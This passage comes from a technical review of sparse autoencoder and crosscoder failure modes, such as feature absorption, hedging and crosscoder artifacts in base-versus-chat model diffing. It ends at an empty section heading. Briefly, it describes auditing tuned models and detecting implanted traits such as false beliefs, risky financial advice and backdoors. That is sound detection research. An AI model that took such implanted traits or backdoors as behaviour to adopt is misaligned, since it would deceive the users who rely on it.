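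A second test covered the latents that did not respond to inserted words. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generated a hypothesis about what each latent detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that should activate the latent, and paraphrased reasoning that should not. To count as a success, the first kind had to activate the latent to at least half its maximum on the original reasoning passages, and the second had to keep it below 5% of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and could stop after three successes of each kind.

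None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations qualified as a genuine detector of reasoning. One was active on a first-person account of stocking an office break room "effectively" and "thoroughly", but not on a plain explanation of how many stickers a girl has left after giving some away. This latent seemed to detect a style of narrating one's own steps.

Many latents with useful precision and recall would probably fail this demanding standard. The models also processed supplied passages rather than solving problems, so the tests don't show what the latents do when a model reasons.

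In a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B, Ma and colleagues added the direction of each of the three top-ranked latents to the activations, at twice that latent's maximum strength. Accuracy on competition mathematics problems fell from 26.7% to 20.0% with one latent and 10.0% with another, and did not change with the third. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. None of the latents improved reasoning, but such strong steering may have disrupted the model. Ma and colleagues do not regard steering as a reliable test of whether a latent represents reasoning.

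They also note that their results do not rule out latents that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or information about reasoning that is spread over many latents or represented nonlinearly. The experiments do not test the theorem, because they do not vary λ or measure how many directions reasoning occupies. Selecting latents by comparing two kinds of text would favour latents that detect common words, even if the SAE also had a latent for reasoning.

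### Nested concepts and feature absorption

Two concepts are nested if one occurs only when the other does. The token "short", for example, always starts with S. *A is for Absorption* shows how nesting can cause a latent for the broader concept to fail to activate on some examples of it.

The paper's toy model has four perpendicular concepts, each of magnitude 1, in 50 dimensions. One is present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned all of them perfectly. In a second test, one of the rarer concepts occurred only together with the common one, still in 5% of inputs. The common concept's latent kept the right direction but switched off whenever the rarer concept was present, and the rarer concept's latent pointed along the sum of the two. The latents for the other two concepts were still correct.

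An input with both concepts shows why this lowers the loss. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for separate latents to 1 for full absorption. The specific latent's direction contains the specific concept plus δ times the broad one, and the broad latent's strength falls by δ to compensate. The reconstruction is exact for every δ. With directions of unit length, the two strengths add up to

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

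This total falls from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1. In the paper's proof, the specific latent's direction can grow longer, so the total falls from 2 to 1. In both cases, the L1 penalty favours full absorption, even when λ is tiny and both concepts are far above the cut-off.

This lowers the sparsity penalty in the same way as merging two concepts, described earlier, but without the extra latent that merging usually requires. A nested pair has only two cases, the broad concept alone and both together, so two latents are enough.

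Spare latents can lower the sparsity penalty in the same way even when concepts are not nested. *Broken Latents*, a study of SAEs with too many or too few latents, describes an SAE with eight latents trained on four independent concepts. The SAE used one of its spare latents for a combination of two concepts and switched off their individual latents whenever both occurred. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives absorption from its own conditions. Under these conditions, separate latents for nested concepts are unstable unless their directions coincide, but absorption makes the latents mutually exclusive and therefore stable.

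*A is for Absorption* reports the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. One latent detected tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short", where a second latent for variants of "short" was active instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as the first latent's on words where that one was active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

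Ablating the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter, but it had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent. The reconstruction therefore still contained the first-letter information, and the model still used it, but the information had moved to a latent that a person would label "short".

To measure how often absorption happens, they looked for words that a probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a case as absorption if a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and its direction overlapped with the probe's. This test misses cases in which the effect is spread across several latents or a main latent is still weakly active. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1, TopK and JumpReLU designs.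 It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents.

Absorption can also be partial. When the broad concept's magnitude varied in the toy model, its latent was sometimes weakly active alongside the specific one. With both concepts at magnitude 1, the broad latent had a strength of 0.22, and when the broad concept's magnitude fell to 0.75, its latent was inactive. Absorption also occurred when the concepts were not perfectly nested. When the specific concept occurred without the broad one 5% of the time, the broad latent's strength on inputs with both was 0.67 instead of 1.

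Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one latent for a family of concepts, such as fruit, replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. Suppose that each member of the family is a shared direction of length 1 plus a distinguishing part of length α, with all these parts perpendicular. If n members are present and each active latent costs a fixed penalty μ, separate latents reconstruct the activation exactly at a cost of nμ. A single family latent costs μ but leaves an error of nα². The family latent is cheaper when

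$$\mu > \frac{\alpha^2\, n}{n - 1}$$

With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two members and about 0.31 for five. As n grows, it approaches 0.25, the penalty at which a single concept of magnitude 0.5 loses its latent under JumpReLU. This kind of absorption is therefore a problem of low magnitude, because it removes the weak difference between members of the family.

Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction with trained TopK SAEs in 16 artificial settings. In 12 of them, the change occurred within one step of the predicted number of active latents. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a latent for the shared direction alongside latents for the differences.

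### Correlated concepts and feature hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the concepts involved. When a dictionary has too few latents for that, a single latent can mix correlated concepts. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this feature hedging and attribute it to the squared error.

Their simplest SAE has one latent to represent two perpendicular concepts of magnitude 1. The broad concept occurs in 25% of inputs, and the specific one occurs in a fifth of those and nowhere else. If the latent points exactly along the broad concept, it misses the specific concept in 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Turning the latent about 13 degrees towards the specific concept reduces the error to about 0.038, because the reconstruction gets slightly worse when the broad concept occurs alone but much better when both occur. This calculation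 leaves out the decoder bias and the sparsity penalty, but it closely matches the trained SAE, whose latent overlapped with the specific concept about a quarter as much as with the broad one.

Other kinds of correlation gave different results:

- When the concepts were independent, the latent learned one of them exactly, and the decoder bias reproduced the average contribution of the other.
- When the second concept was twice as likely in the presence of the first, but could also occur alone, the latent mixed them under a light L1 penalty and learned the first correctly under a penalty 100 times as large. A mixed latent is also active on inputs with only the second concept, which the penalty discourages.
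- When the second concept was half as likely in the presence of the first, the latent contained a negative amount of it. A larger penalty did not help, because a negative component doesn't make the latent active more often.

With two latents, the SAE learned both concepts correctly in the last two cases.

*Broken Latents* extends this to 20 concepts, with magnitudes from 20 down to 1 and frequencies that rise to 30% as the magnitudes fall. With only five latents and independent concepts, the SAE represented exactly the five concepts with the highest pc², as the earlier calculation predicts, and omitted the others because of their lower variance. The researchers then made one of the omitted concepts occur whenever either of two represented concepts did. It still had no latent of its own, but the correlation caused both of those concepts' latents to contain part of it, and each also contained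 a negative amount of the other represented concept.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. As a control, they also continued training an unextended copy on the same text. If an existing latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, its direction should change along the new latent's direction. In Gemma-2-2B, this change was much larger in narrow dictionaries than in wide ones, but still exceeded chance at 65,536 latents. It was also larger in BatchTopK SAEs than in SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages some kinds of mixing.

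Hedging limits one remedy for absorption, the Matryoshka SAE. This type of SAE must reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small set of latents, then with progressively larger sets that include it. The small set has to cover the broad concepts without specific latents, which makes absorption less likely. But the small set is a narrow dictionary, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues achieved a better balance between the two problems by changing the weight of each set in the loss, though neither problem disappeared.

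### Too few active latents

Hedging can also occur when a dictionary has enough latents but too few can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. One concept was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five correctly. Another SAE started from the correct solution but was allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the four concepts each took on part of the fifth. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative part of it instead.

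A larger model had 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time. With only five active latents, a dictionary containing the 50 correct directions had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, even though every one of its latents mixed concepts. Researchers who compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given number of active latents may therefore prefer the wrong dictionary. With 18 active latents, the SAE also mixed concepts, but many of its latents were still correct.

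The number of concepts in a language model's activation is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to estimate it indirectly by measuring how much latents' directions overlap with arbitrary activations. Most concepts are absent from any given activation, so a latent for a single concept should usually overlap very little, while a latent that mixes concepts overlaps with many activations. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this overlap rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active at once. Probes that used only a few latents also worked best on SAEs with about 200 active latents. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents.

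There may be no single best number of active latents, however. In *A is for Absorption*, the best individual latents for first letters came from Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with roughly 25–100 active latents, depending on the layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the best number differs between latents, because at 750 active latents some seemed to become purer and others more mixed.

These problems can arise without large differences in magnitude, as tests on a large artificial dataset show. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a dataset with 16,384 known concepts, many of them nested or correlated, in 768 dimensions. The concepts' average magnitudes before adjustment for nesting ranged only from 4 to 5, although their frequencies varied widely. They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents, and none recovered the concepts perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched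 the true concepts best despite reconstructing the activations relatively poorly.

### Telling the causes apart

Changing one property at a time can often distinguish these causes, which a probe cannot do. The table combines the calculations and toy models above with the GPT-2 results on occlusion. The last column describes what happens when the concept occurs independently of the others.

| Cause | Raise the concept's magnitude | Widen the dictionary | Allow more active latents | Remove the correlation |
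|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | latent more likely | little gain in GPT-2 | no gain from a weaker penalty in GPT-2 | can still occur |
| Spread over many directions | more recovered | no gain if the directions are already covered | more recovered | can still occur |
| Absorption | persists | worse | less common | disappears |
| Hedging | own latent possible, at another concept's expense | less mixing | less mixing, up to the right number | mixing disappears |

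Changing magnitude is the clearest way to distinguish occlusion from absorption. Weakening the indirect objects in GPT-2 brought back latents for the subjects, but absorption doesn't respond this way. If a broad and a specific concept both have magnitude 1, full absorption reduces the total strength by 0.59. If the broad concept has magnitude 10, the reduction is 0.95, so strengthening the broad concept increases the incentive for absorption. A spread-out concept benefits from greater magnitude, but the magnitude it needs grows with the square root of the number of directions. For the SAE to recover the same share, a concept spread over 900 directions must be three times as strong as one spread over 100.

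Width is a less reliable guide, because widening a dictionary can both reduce hedging and increase absorption. If a latent appears only in the wider dictionary, the smaller one may have lacked it because of hedging or because the concept was too rare to have its own latent.

It also helps to find out where the concept's direction ended up. The method used for the word "short" can do this. It finds the latents that matter when the expected one is inactive, removes the concept's direction from them, and checks whether they still affect the output. Absorption puts the direction in a few specific latents, while hedging puts small amounts of it in the latents of many correlated concepts. If an L1 penalty has suppressed a weak or spread-out concept, most of it is in the residual, although a weak concept may also slightly tilt a stronger concept's latent.

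Ma and colleagues did not apply this method to their reasoning latents, so absorption could still explain their results. A latent for "let's break this down" might contain part of a general reasoning direction, just as the latent for "short" contained "starts with S". Inserting the phrase into ordinary text would activate the latent whether or not it contained part of that direction.

Because the names were paired at random, hedging is as unlikely as absorption to explain the missing subject names in GPT-2. Edits that used a single vector for each subject succeeded, which is some evidence that the concept is not spread over hundreds of directions. The number of active latents is harder to rule out as a cause. Too many active latents can also cause mixing, and the SAEs with weak penalties may have used far more than the three that each query needed.

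## Comparing two models: weak shared concepts mistaken for new ones

Makelov and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the L1 penalty, because every SAE in their main experiments had one. A 2025 study of a related kind of dictionary came closer to isolating it by training one version with an L1 penalty and one without, on the same activations. In the version with the penalty, thousands of latents appeared exclusive to one of two language models, but most of them represented something both models contained.

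### One dictionary for two models

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chatbot by training it further on conversations. This chat-tuning needs far less computation than the original training, so researchers hope to find out what it changed by comparing the two models, without understanding the whole model. They call this model diffing, and it could be used to audit tuned models.

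Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary for this purpose, the crosscoder. It takes the activations of both models at the same layer for the same text. Each latent has a single strength, computed from both activations, but two directions, one for reconstructing each model. With b for the base model, c for the chat model and λ scaled as before, the loss is

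$$L = \lVert x^{b} - \hat{x}^{b} \rVert^2 + \lVert x^{c} - \hat{x}^{c} \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i f_i \big( \lVert d_i^{b} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{c} \rVert \big)$$

If the base model lacks a concept, the base direction of that concept's latent doesn't improve the reconstruction, so the penalty shrinks it to zero. Comparing the lengths of each latent's two directions should show which concepts tuning added. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model and exclusive to the tuned model. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, and the researchers could not readily interpret most of them.

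### How the penalty erases the weaker copy

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that a base direction can shrink to zero even when the base model has the concept. They call this Complete Shrinkage.

Suppose a concept has magnitude 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and one latent represents it in both. The loss splits into one term per model, so soft thresholding applies to each copy separately. At λ = 0.5, the latent contributes 0.5 to the chat reconstruction and nothing to the base reconstruction. The concept looks exclusive to the chat model, and its base copy stays in the residual.

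A weak shared concept can be mistaken for a new one even if its base copy stays above the cut-off. Minder and colleagues label a latent "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. A concept with magnitude 1 in the chat model and 0.6 in the base model shrinks to 0.5 and 0.1, which just meets this definition. The distortion is small for strong concepts, since magnitudes of 10 and 6 shrink only to 9.5 and 5.5.

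This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths. If it used the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(‖dᵇ‖² + ‖dᶜ‖²), both copies would shrink in the same proportion, and the base copy in the first example would stay 40% as strong as the chat copy. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it helps to reveal model-specific latents, but it also creates false differences between the models. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that the combined length produces no exclusive latents at all.

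### One concept, two latents

The second failure, Latent Decoupling, can affect strong concepts too. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction, but the base model uses it in stories and news while the chat model uses it in news and conversations. An ideal crosscoder would have three latents: a shared one for news, a base-only one for stories and a chat-only one for conversations.

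Two latents can give the same reconstruction, with a base-only latent active on stories and news and a chat-only latent active on news and conversations. On a news article, a shared latent of strength 1 with two directions of length 1 adds 2λ(1 + 1) = 4λ to the L1 loss. The two exclusive latents add 2λ each, which is also 4λ. The L1 loss is therefore the same for both solutions, but the two-latent solution uses one latent fewer. Its chat-only latent is misleading, because the base model also represents the concept on news.

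BatchTopK distinguishes the two solutions because it limits the number of active latents instead of their total strength. On news, the ideal crosscoder has one active latent and the other has two. BatchTopK also has no penalty that shrinks the directions, so Minder and colleagues expected it to reduce both problems.

### Latent Scaling

To check whether a chat-only latent is really exclusive, Minder and colleagues measure how well it would explain the base model if it were allowed to. The method, Latent Scaling, has three steps:

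1. Take the latent's strength f(x) on each input and its chat direction d.
2. Find the number β for which βf(x)d comes closest to a target vector y(x) from the base model, in squared error over many inputs.
3. Repeat this with the corresponding target from the chat model, and divide the base value of β by the chat value.

The best β has a simple formula:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\, \big(d \cdot y(x)\big)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_x f(x)^2}$$

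If the latent is either on or off and its direction has length 1, β is the concept's magnitude in the target times the share of the latent's active inputs on which the target contains the concept. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

Each failure is detected with a different target. For Complete Shrinkage, the target is the activation minus the contributions of all the other latents, which gives the error ratio. For Latent Decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction, which gives the reconstruction ratio. In the example with magnitudes 1 and 0.4, β is 2 for the chat model and 0.8 for the base model, so the error ratio is 0.4, the true ratio of the magnitudes. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because the base reconstruction does not contain the concept. In the news example, if news and conversations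 are equally common and λ is small, the error ratio is about 0 and the reconstruction ratio is about 0.5.

### How many latents fail

The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, at the middle layer. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6. They repeated the test on four other pairs of models.

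| Models compared | L1: exclusive to tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical tuning | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
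| A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

These percentages depend on the threshold. In the Gemma chat comparison, the L1 crosscoder had only 201 latents with both ratios below 0.4, so at least 93% of its chat-only latents would have failed at that threshold. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 such latents, even though only 134 of its latents counted as chat-only by the length comparison. It therefore had more latents that were largely specific to the chat model than the L1 crosscoder did, but most of them still had a base direction of some length.

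The 67% also doesn't measure how many weak concepts the penalty erased. The error ratios of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents reached only about 0.5, so nearly all of the 2,132 must have failed on the reconstruction ratio, which points to Latent Decoupling. Complete Shrinkage did occur, since an error ratio of 0.5 means the residual contains a copy about half as strong as the one in the chat model, but the study doesn't count it separately.

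Pairs of near-duplicate latents explain little of the decoupling. The researchers found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), and in about 60% of these pairs the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. In most other cases of decoupling, the base reconstruction presumably combined several latents to represent what one chat-only latent represented.

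As an independent check, Minder and colleagues applied the test to an L1 crosscoder that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) had trained for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. This crosscoder used the same models and layer but had only 16,384 latents, 265 of them chat-only. Its error ratios were even higher than those of the first crosscoder, which suggests more Complete Shrinkage. The evidence for decoupling was more mixed, as about 18% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the range covering the central 95% of shared latents, but only 1% were in the central 50%. Some chat-only latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones on both measures.

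### Do the surviving latents explain the chat model's behaviour?

Latent Scaling measures what the activations contain but not how the models use it. To test causal effects, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation, added the contributions of selected latents along their chat directions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another) between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. The divergence should fall if the selected latents contain what makes the chat model behave differently from the base model.

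The researchers used 512 conversations to compare 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, which they ranked by the relative lengths of their directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half that looked most exclusive to the chat model reduced the divergence by 50% over tokens 2 to 10 of the response, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked most exclusive did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

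With all latents included, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by the same amount, 78% near the start of responses and 59% over whole responses. The L1 crosscoder had therefore kept the latents that matter for chat behaviour, but it had mixed them with many false ones, and the two kinds could not be told apart by the lengths of their directions.

The latents still left much of the difference unexplained. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the reconstruction did. About 40% of BatchTopK's chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at those markers alone reduced the divergence as much as adding the best half of the latents.

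Many of BatchTopK's chat-only latents were easy to interpret. One activated strongly on the false statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on the true statement that it is in Paris. Another responded to requests for harmful instructions. When the researchers added its direction while the model processed "How do I make cheese?", the model first refused to give instructions and then gave some general information.

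### How close this comes to a test of the penalty

This is a more direct test of the L1 penalty than the GPT-2 study because the sparsity rule changes while the models, layer, text and number of latents stay the same. The test is still imperfect because the two Gemma crosscoders started training with directions of different lengths, and the BatchTopK version explained more of the variance (88% compared with 85%).

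BatchTopK also favours shared latents, because a latent counts once towards the limit on active latents whether it serves one model or both. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a chat-only latent that lowers it by 1.0 in one. When they selected the strongest latents separately for each model, more chat-only latents appeared, but decoupling increased and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not rise. Some of BatchTopK's low error rate may therefore come from favouring shared latents rather than from the absence of an L1 penalty.

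The failure also differs from the one in GPT-2, where most subject names had no latent at all and a stronger name was present in the same activation. Here the concept has a latent, and only its weaker copy disappears. The stronger copy is in another model's activation and does not compete with it. Complete Shrinkage is therefore good evidence that the L1 cut-off affects real dictionaries, but it is not a case of feature occlusion. Feature occlusion leads a researcher to miss a concept, while Complete Shrinkage leads them to think that a shared concept belongs to only one model.

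### When BatchTopK misses real differences

Later work largely agrees with the criticism of the L1 crosscoder but finds that BatchTopK misses real differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already found that exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. In a toy model, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, but not when it had 4,096 for 450. Their explanation is that a shared latent reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one must be active more often to be worth including.

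In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) avoid this competition by training a BatchTopK SAE on the chat activation minus the base activation. A concept with magnitude 10 in both models cancels out, while one with magnitude 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model leaves 0.6. This SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL divergence gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder.

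Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, keep the crosscoder but reserve some latents for each model. In a toy model with 2,048 known concepts, every crosscoder design learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones. Reserving latents helped the crosscoder find more of the exclusive concepts, but usually also led it to label more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile when missing a difference is worse than a false alarm.

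Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure of BatchTopK in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They studied ten models, each tuned to have one narrow trait, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. Such tuning changes the activations only slightly and on few inputs, but it can change behaviour a great deal. They counted a method as successful if it found a latent that fitted the trait and changed the relevant behaviour when added to or subtracted from the activations. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents succeeded for four or five models (the paper gives both figures), and one with 400 succeeded for four.

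Their own version, which also uses BatchTopK, succeeded for all ten. It reserves 80% of its latents for differences and adds a loss term that penalizes those latents' error in reconstructing the difference between the two activations. It also trains partly on responses written by each model, which makes the differences larger. Its variance explained was usually within one or two percentage points of the standard crosscoders', so that measure would hardly have revealed the missing traits. The researchers also compared a model with an identical copy of itself to check for false alarms, and no latent stood out as exclusive.

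These results fit the earlier account of how squared error neglects low-variance concepts, but the changes were both small and rare, so the experiment does not show how much each property contributed.

Recent work has moved towards these designs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses a TopK crosscoder with 6% of its latents reserved for shared concepts. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) still uses an L1 crosscoder, but it penalizes only the latents' strengths, not the lengths of their directions, so it does not push the weaker direction to zero in the way described above.

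None of these methods can establish that a concept is new to the tuned model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned during tuning from an old one that the tuned model uses in new contexts. Kassem and colleagues found evidence of an old concept being reused. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but it endorsed the claim when the researchers added the latent direction they had found for the tuned model's false belief.

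## Measuring a direction's effect and training dictionaries on it

The dictionaries described so far learn mainly from activations, so a weak concept gets no extra priority for having a large causal effect. Several groups have tried to change this by measuring how different directions affect the network's output and using those measurements to train dictionaries. This is worthwhile only if the size of a direction's activation is a poor guide to its effect in real networks, as it is in the yes-or-no example.

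### Size and effect in GPT-2

Suppose a reconstruction differs from the activation by a small vector δ. The squared error depends only on the length of δ, but the change in the network's prediction loss also depends on its direction:

$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot \delta = \lVert g \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta$$

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each coordinate of the activation, and θ is the angle between g and δ. For a given length, a small error changes the loss most when it lies along g and hardly at all when it is perpendicular to g.

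Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) that SAEs tend to neglect weakly represented concepts that strongly influence the output. To test how well a vector's length predicts its effect, they added random vectors to GPT-2's activations and measured the change in prediction loss. The correlation was weak. The estimate g · δ predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for short vectors. The effect of a perturbation could vary as much as a thousandfold with its direction.

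The thousandfold figure is unsurprising because, among 1,000 random directions, a few will happen to be almost perpendicular to the gradient. That alone would typically make the largest value of g · δ more than 1,000 times the smallest. The random directions also did not correspond to known concepts, so the test does not show that weak concepts have large effects.

Olmo and colleagues also looked at differences between pairs of real activations. If activations are sums of concepts, these differences are combinations of concept directions. From layer 3 onwards, the loss changed faster along these differences than along random directions, including random directions with the same covariance as real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, made a similar comparison at layer 6 with much larger changes to the activations and found hardly any difference.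 The extra sensitivity may therefore exist only very close to the original activation.

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that the direction in which GPT-2 Small's activations before layer 10 vary most, their first principal component (PC1), has little effect on the model's predictions. At every position except the first, they replaced the activation's component in this direction with its value from other text. The predictions barely changed (a KL divergence of 0.01). Doing the same to any of the next 29 principal components changed them more.

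An ordinary SAE nevertheless reproduced this component accurately. It also had a cluster of 593 latents, just under 2% of those in use, that pointed partly away from this direction. An SAE that Braun and colleagues trained on the network's output had only two latents in that cluster. Training on squared error can therefore use latents for variation that the model hardly uses. This is the opposite of the problem with the missing subject names, and it does not show that the neglected directions matter.

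### How many latents affect the output

If squared error favours variation with little effect, widening a dictionary should add active latents faster than influential ones. Sarkar and Deka (2026) tested this in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, using published SAEs with 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. To estimate a latent's effect, they multiplied its strength by the rate at which the output changes with that strength. They averaged the absolute value over 200 passages of ordinary text and counted a latent as influential if its average exceeded a fixed threshold.

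Across this 64-fold increase in width, the number of latents active on more than one token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number of influential latents grew only 4.35-fold (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 4.9), from 328 to 1,427.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of threshold, which that interval does not reflect. Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that 2% of latents in the narrowest SAE, or 328, would pass. With a threshold about a third as high, the count grew 12-fold, and with one a tenth as high it grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active latents. The researchers had specified in advance that growth should stay below tenfold for at least four of five thresholds, but it did for only three. They attribute the failures to noise at low thresholds.

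The result also depends on comparing SAEs with similar numbers of active latents. In a set of SAEs where that number varied with width, the number of influential latents grew about 88-fold. Even in the matched set, the influential count fell from 328 to 171 before rising again. Sarkar and Deka suspect that it fell because latents split. When one latent splits into two, each has a smaller average effect, and both may fall below the threshold. Splitting could also lower the counts in the widest dictionaries, even if those dictionaries represent the influential directions better.

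A higher count does not necessarily mean a dictionary has found more concepts. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one, which activated nearly every latent, the count rose more than ninefold.

Sarkar and Deka also estimated how many independent directions affect the output at all, which they call the layer's causal dimensionality. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to the activation. The eigenvalues of the average of JᵀJ measure the output's squared sensitivity along a set of perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of their total, the causal dimensionality is

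$$\kappa = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Equal sensitivity to two directions gives κ = 2, while a split of 99% to 1% gives about 1.06. Computing κ directly would have taken too much compute. Extrapolating from the influential counts at the four largest widths gave 1,990, close to the maximum of 2,304, but the 95% interval ran from 545 to 5,130. Another measure based on the same scores gave about 280. These data therefore cannot show whether the layer's output depends on nearly all directions or only a small fraction of them.

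### What the residual contains

If a dictionary omits an influential concept, the concept's contribution should be in the residual. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the residuals of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 into two parts. They fitted a linear function that predicts the residual from the original activation, leaving an unpredictable remainder r:

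$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + b + r$$

In the yes-or-no example, a dictionary that reproduces only formality leaves a residual equal to the negation component minus its average. This residual is a linear function of the activation, so r is zero. A concept that a dictionary omits entirely should therefore appear mainly in the predictable part. Errors that depend on which latents the SAE activates may be nonlinear and can appear in r.

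The linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. The cosine between the predicted residual and the activation was only about 0.5. Shrinkage would make the two point in nearly the same direction, so it does not explain this result. In the middle layers, the predictable part of the residual was smaller for wider dictionaries with the same number of active latents, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size.

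Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of one dictionary's residual. These SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the unpredictable part. Latents from the predictable part scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that the predictable part contains more of the missing concepts. Engels and colleagues extrapolate to wider dictionaries and expect some of the predictable part to remain at any width.

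They measured how each part of the residual affects the output by adding it back to the reconstruction and recording how much of the lost prediction accuracy returned. Both parts restored accuracy roughly in proportion to their size, though the predictable part may have restored slightly more.

Earlier work by Wes Gurnee suggested that residuals matter more than their size implies. Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions changed GPT-2's predictions much more than adding random errors of the same length did. Lee and Heimersheim found that the gap mostly disappeared when the random errors had the same covariance as differences between real activations, though the results varied between layers.

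These two studies are evidence that residuals don't consist largely of unusually influential directions. But their results are averages over ordinary text, which could hide one influential concept among many unimportant ones. Residuals may also matter more for particular tasks. Braun and colleagues cite work by Samuel Marks and co-workers in which a significant share of some causal effects passed through the residual instead of the latents.

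### Reconstruction quality and control over the output

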